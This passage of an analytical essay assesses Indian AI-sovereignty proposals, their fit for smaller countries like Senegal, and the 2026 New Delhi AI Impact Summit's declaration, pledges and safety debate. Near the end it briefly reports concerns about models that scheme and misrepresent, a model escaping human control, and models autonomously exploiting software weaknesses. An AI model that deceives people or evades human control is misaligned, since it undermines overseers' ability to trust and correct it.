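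Interdependence protects a country only if others would struggle without what it supplies. Many developing countries already have a niche in AI, but it is a bad one. 9DASHLINE notes that the supply chain relies on their underpaid labor and natural resources. Dhar presumably has a better niche in mind, but a country can't simply choose a valuable one. Getting one may require much of the investment in education and research that Suri recommends for India.

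### Does the advice suit smaller countries?

Sovereign AI means models, data and compute that a country controls itself, wholly or in part. Most countries can't achieve full control, so Joshi recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds what it can and relies on several foreign partners for the rest. This is compatible with Suri's position. He never asks India to make everything itself, admits that its start-ups can't yet compete on equal terms in foundation models, and wants foreign companies to open laboratories and train workers in India.

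Joshi's remedy fits small countries less well than the diagnosis does. The two cases are India, with 1.4 billion people, and the United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. In a joint project, the Emirati company G42 and its partners will build a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian data rules. India could get those terms because G42 wanted to enter its market, but Senegal lacks both India's large market and the UAE's money.

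G42 reportedly plans to build, own and operate similar facilities for other governments. This may be the only affordable way for a poor country to get a supercomputer, but Suri's old question about who can cut off access would apply to the Emirates as much as to the United States.

Suri's recommendations for India would carry over to a country like Senegal unevenly:

- Open models carry over best. A university in Dakar can download one as easily as a start-up in Bengaluru can, though it needs chips or a cloud account to run it.
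- Digitizing radio archives in Wolof would be cheap next to buying GPUs, and foreign companies have little commercial reason to do it.
- Opening government datasets is useful if local firms exist to use them. If they don't, the main beneficiaries could be foreign companies, which is close to what Suri means by digital colonialism.
- Standards work is expensive for one small country. A regional body could send a single team on behalf of many.
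- Thousands of GPUs, 25 research universities and laboratories paid for by IT giants don't carry over at all.

Some governments may reasonably decide to put little effort into sovereignty. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it. For example, a clinic that needs a diagnostic tool this year gains little from a national model that might be ready in five years.

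A government that takes this route would want different things from international agreements than India does. It would care about prices and whether foreign models work in its languages, but above all it would want assurances that no supplier or foreign government will suddenly withdraw access. Suri worried about sudden withdrawal in 2022, but his 2025 paper doesn't propose a way to prevent it.

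## The 2026 New Delhi summit and Suri's part in it

India hosted the fourth AI summit, the India AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first held in the Global South. The Indian government justified the meeting in terms much like those Suri had used since 2022. In *About the Summit*, the organizers complained that a few nations and corporations hold most AI resources, and promised to amplify the voice of the Global South. Suri also had a small part in the event, hosting a podcast series he made with India's IT ministry.

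### From safety to impact

The organizers built the program around three "sutras", or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven working groups called "chakras". The groups covered skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, energy-efficient systems, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. India was more interested in discussing how hospitals, schools, farmers and government offices could use AI than in discussing how to make the most advanced models safe.

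*For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley summit's declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. One of the New Delhi working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI".

Word counts are a crude measure, but diplomats argue over words like these, so "safety" was probably dropped on purpose. Britain had also dropped the word, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If India wanted both governments to sign, it had good reason to avoid the word.

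### What governments and companies signed

The list of endorsers published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Other sources give different totals, partly because countries kept joining. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) gave an early count of 86 countries and two organizations. Singh and colleagues' table has 92 countries plus the two organizations, which seems to count the organizations twice. China and Russia signed, as did the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris.

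The declaration has no legal force. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times, and governments mostly "take note" of the projects it lists, a diplomatic phrase that commits nobody to join or pay for them. One project is the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes wider access to basic AI resources. Separately, 25 countries and organizations endorsed the charter. Another project is the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that have worked in one country and that other countries might copy.

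The Global South is less well represented among the signatories than the publicity suggests. All 27 members of the European Union signed, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did, among them Senegal, Kenya and Rwanda. Nigeria and South Africa did not sign, and neither did the African Union Commission, which had endorsed the Paris statement. Little can be inferred from any one absence, since a government may not have got round to signing a document that requires so little of it.

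Thirteen AI developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam, signed a separate set of voluntary commitments. They agreed to publish anonymized statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. If the companies keep their promise, better testing could help a Wolof speaker in Senegal, for example.

### Money and crowds

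Companies also announced investments totaling over $200 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *India AI Summit 2026*, which named the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani among the investors. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a higher figure, more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw terms AI Impact Summit a grand success* (2026). Even the lower figure is about 150 times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, though these are pledges that companies can later delay or reduce.

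The government also set its own target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. The headline announcements kept the emphasis on chips that Suri had complained about a year earlier.

Published attendance figures range from about 300,000 to 600,000 because they count different things:

- More than 300,000 people had registered by the middle of the week, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21*. Nearly 250,000 visitors, most of them under 30, had already toured the exhibition.
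- More than 500,000 people had visited the exhibition by the evening of February 20, by Vaishnaw's count.
- About 600,000 attended in person over the full six days, February 16–21, according to Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a government page. The same page gives a further 900,000 for online viewing, but that is a count of views, not people.

The organizers had paused new registrations around the time of the first count because the site was full, so the 600,000 may include many people who came on more than one day. Either way, the attendance reflects public interest in an AI exhibition, since diplomats were a tiny part of the crowd.

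### A podcast made with the ministry

The episode notes for Suri's series, *AI Futures: The Road to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, describe it as a collaboration with India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and as the "intellectual prelude" to the summit, though at least eight episodes came out after the summit, between March 19 and May 5. The notes don't use the word "official", but the series is official in substance because the host ministry helped make it. The guests included the president of Cisco, a 16-year-old founder of an AI company, and the head of BharatGen, a government-backed project to build AI models for Indian languages.

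The same ministry is responsible for the IndiaAI Mission, so Suri has worked with a department whose policies he assesses. That doesn't show that he softened his views. He had criticized the mission in detail in February 2025, and the series discusses India's weaknesses, such as its small share of the world's AI research. But few hosts would use a ministry's series to attack its summit, so a lack of criticism there is little evidence that he approves of it. His work with the ministry is a reason to give slightly less weight to any praise he offers the summit elsewhere, and more weight to any criticism.

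It would help if publishers mentioned Suri's connection to *AI Futures*. The notes to his March 2026 interview with the Carnegie Endowment describe him as a scholar, investor, author and host of *The Great Tech Game* but leave out *AI Futures*, though he may have mentioned it on air.

### Schneider and the question of a treaty

On March 25 Suri released an episode with Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who is helping to organize the 2027 summit. Schneider led the negotiations for the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, adopted in 2024.

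The episode is titled *Switzerland 2027: Is a Global AI Treaty Possible?* The notes repeat that question but don't include Schneider's or Suri's answer. Other questions in the notes are who should be liable when AI causes harm, whether AI will displace 10 to 20 percent of office jobs within five years, and how a small country can compete with the United States and China. The notes outline Schneider's view on the last question, which is that Switzerland has no single national AI strategy and lets its approach develop from the bottom up.

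India persuaded 90 countries to endorse the New Delhi declaration, but it is not binding. Schneider's treaty, which he negotiated with 55 countries, binds those that ratify it. A binding treaty with support as broad as the declaration's would require the United States and China to accept limits. They accepted none in New Delhi, so such a treaty seems unlikely soon.

Suri may not want such a treaty. His proposals for India, such as better work on technical standards and a consensus on guardrails, could go ahead without one. A binding treaty would also make it harder for India to follow his advice to regulate later.

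### The *Grand Tamasha* interview

On March 11, 2026, less than three weeks after the summit closed, Suri discussed it with host Milan Vaishnav on *Grand Tamasha*, the Carnegie Endowment's podcast about India. The episode notes call the summit "part diplomatic showcase, part investment pitch, and part declaration of ambition", but they don't attribute that description to Suri. They list the topics discussed without separating the two men's opinions, so anyone who wants Suri's own verdict has to listen to the 48-minute recording.

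Four of the five topics listed for the conversation are domestic: India's "elusive" DeepSeek moment, its own language models, the effect of AI on its service industry, and the use of its scientific talent. The fifth is the evolution of the AI summits, so the change in their purpose came up, but the notes don't indicate whether Suri welcomed it.

If Suri thought something was missing from the summit, it was most likely research, because he had been saying for more than a year that India neglected it. This is an inference from his earlier work, and he may have told Vaishnav something different.

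Suri's 2025 paper also provides standards for judging what India gained, even without his own assessment. India won broader support for a summit text than any previous host had. The charter on access to AI resources resembles his proposal for shared cloud computing and data. The declaration also endorses open-source applications, but only "where appropriate", which is weaker support than Suri wanted.

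### Leading the Global South with American technology

A month before the summit, the AI Now Institute argued that India was presenting itself as the leader of a new technological non-alignment while still depending on Big Tech for infrastructure and innovation. It pointed out that Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate payments on India's open network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had plans for Indian schools, farms or hospitals. AI Now doubted that India's start-ups would be more than "barnacles on the hull" of the companies that own the models and the computing power. It also noted that India exports software platforms to other developing countries, so it can be the stronger party in an unequal relationship as well as the weaker one.

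The summit partly bore this out. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) records complaints of corporate capture and that civil society was physically excluded. But some of the investment came from Indian companies, Reliance and Adani, rather than American ones. Their data centers will presumably still run on American chips.

Suri shares much of AI Now's diagnosis, as his writing on digital colonialism and DeepSeek shows, but he rejects, at least by implication, its aim of challenging the power of these companies. He wants India to partner with them and have them open laboratories in the country.

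The disagreement is about whether the dependence is temporary. A start-up that builds on an American model might learn enough to replace it, or it might still be reselling the same model in ten years. Suri's argument for training researchers is strongest here, because without them the second outcome is much more likely.

Suri has not answered the point about India's exports, which he has encouraged. But a Kenyan official could reasonably ask an Indian supplier the same questions Suri asked in 2022 about who owns the data and who extracts the most value.

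### A declaration that binds nobody

The declaration is voluntary, and opinions differ on how much that matters. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) credits it with a more representative group of signatories but calls its governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin". In the institute's view, investment overshadowed those commitments, and the text includes little on how countries short of infrastructure, computing capacity or capital are supposed to share in "democratized" AI. The institute also regrets that the New Delhi summit produced no new coalition of middle powers, whereas Paris had produced one on environmentally sustainable AI.

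The best defense of the looser text is that far fewer countries would have signed a stricter one. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. The group wrote a guidance note on the issues a national AI policy should cover, and 22 countries endorsed it. In a June 2026 interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Ravindran said that almost none of those countries would have supported the note if it had been prescriptive.

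He is probably right, and the same is surely true of the declaration. If so, the number of signatures is poor evidence of success, because governments sign more readily when a text requires less of them. The clearest case is the United States, which had not signed the Paris statement but could sign in New Delhi without changing anything it did.

Suri has not answered this criticism in his published writing. He is not well placed to make it himself, since his own international proposals all depend on voluntary cooperation. But he had asked India to build a coalition around open-source standards, and the summit did not produce one, so it fell short by his own test on that point.

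### Frontier risks and Ravindran's reply

The other common complaint is that India pushed aside the risks from the most advanced AI systems, which Britain had started the summit series to address. Ravindran gave the fullest reply in the June interview. His interviewer, Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, was sympathetic and rejected the complaint before he spoke. Ravindran had also led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, so he was defending his own work.

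He began by saying that more than 60 percent of the summit's events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". The episode notes change this to 60 percent on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", which sounds better but leaves out access. The critics think access displaced safety, so a figure that combines the two can't show whether they are right.

His working group's results are better evidence. Besides the guidance note, the group designed the Trusted AI Commons, a repository of benchmarks, testing methods and good practice for places with little data or money. Rwanda's health ministry, for example, might look there for a way to test whether an AI medical assistant gives dangerous advice in Kinyarwanda. This is safety work that the earlier summits had neglected. However, Ravindran admitted that governments had not committed enough money for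 the Commons to develop its own tests, so for now it can only collect existing ones.

None of this deals with the dangers discussed at Bletchley, such as a model that escapes human control. The company commitments, which cover usage statistics and languages, do not address them either. Ravindran called the commitments a reasonable achievement, but said the group had kept them "lightweight" and that two companies, which he did not name, had still declined to sign. At Seoul, by contrast, 16 companies had made commitments about frontier safety.

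Ravindran rebuts the claim that India ignored safety, but on frontier risks he mostly concedes the facts and defends the choice. He argued that AI could improve basic health care, schooling and public services in the Global South, and that it would be wrong to open that conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". His priority is understandable, but the number is rhetorical, and much of his argument depends on the risk being very small. A host who believed it was 5 percent could hardly leave it out of the declaration.

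Others at Carnegie worry more, including the Endowment's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. He thinks governments and companies still don't take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough, and cites early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent. He doesn't want development to slow down, so one can share much of India's enthusiasm and still think the summit left something out.

The choice has also looked worse since February, because a frontier risk has become a practical problem for India. By June, AI models could find and exploit software weaknesses on their own, which Ravindran said people had not expected. He thought defenders could use the same models to repair their systems first. But India would have to rely on foreign models to do it, and he wasn't sure Indian ones could help, "because we did not focus on this at the beginning".

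Suri has made no known statement on whether the summit neglected frontier risks. The notes to the *AI Futures* episodes list questions about jobs, energy, children's mental health and data. The closest to frontier risks is a question for Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, about how to embed trust, ethics and human values in AI agents. Suri's preference for innovation first puts him closer to Ravindran than to the critics, but he hasn't made Ravindran's argument himself.

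Ravindran also addressed the concentration of power that worries Suri. Two countries control the most capable models, and he thinks India should negotiate for fair access and also try to join the two, using access to its large market as leverage. Suri might well agree, but Senegal would then be dealing with three powers instead of two.
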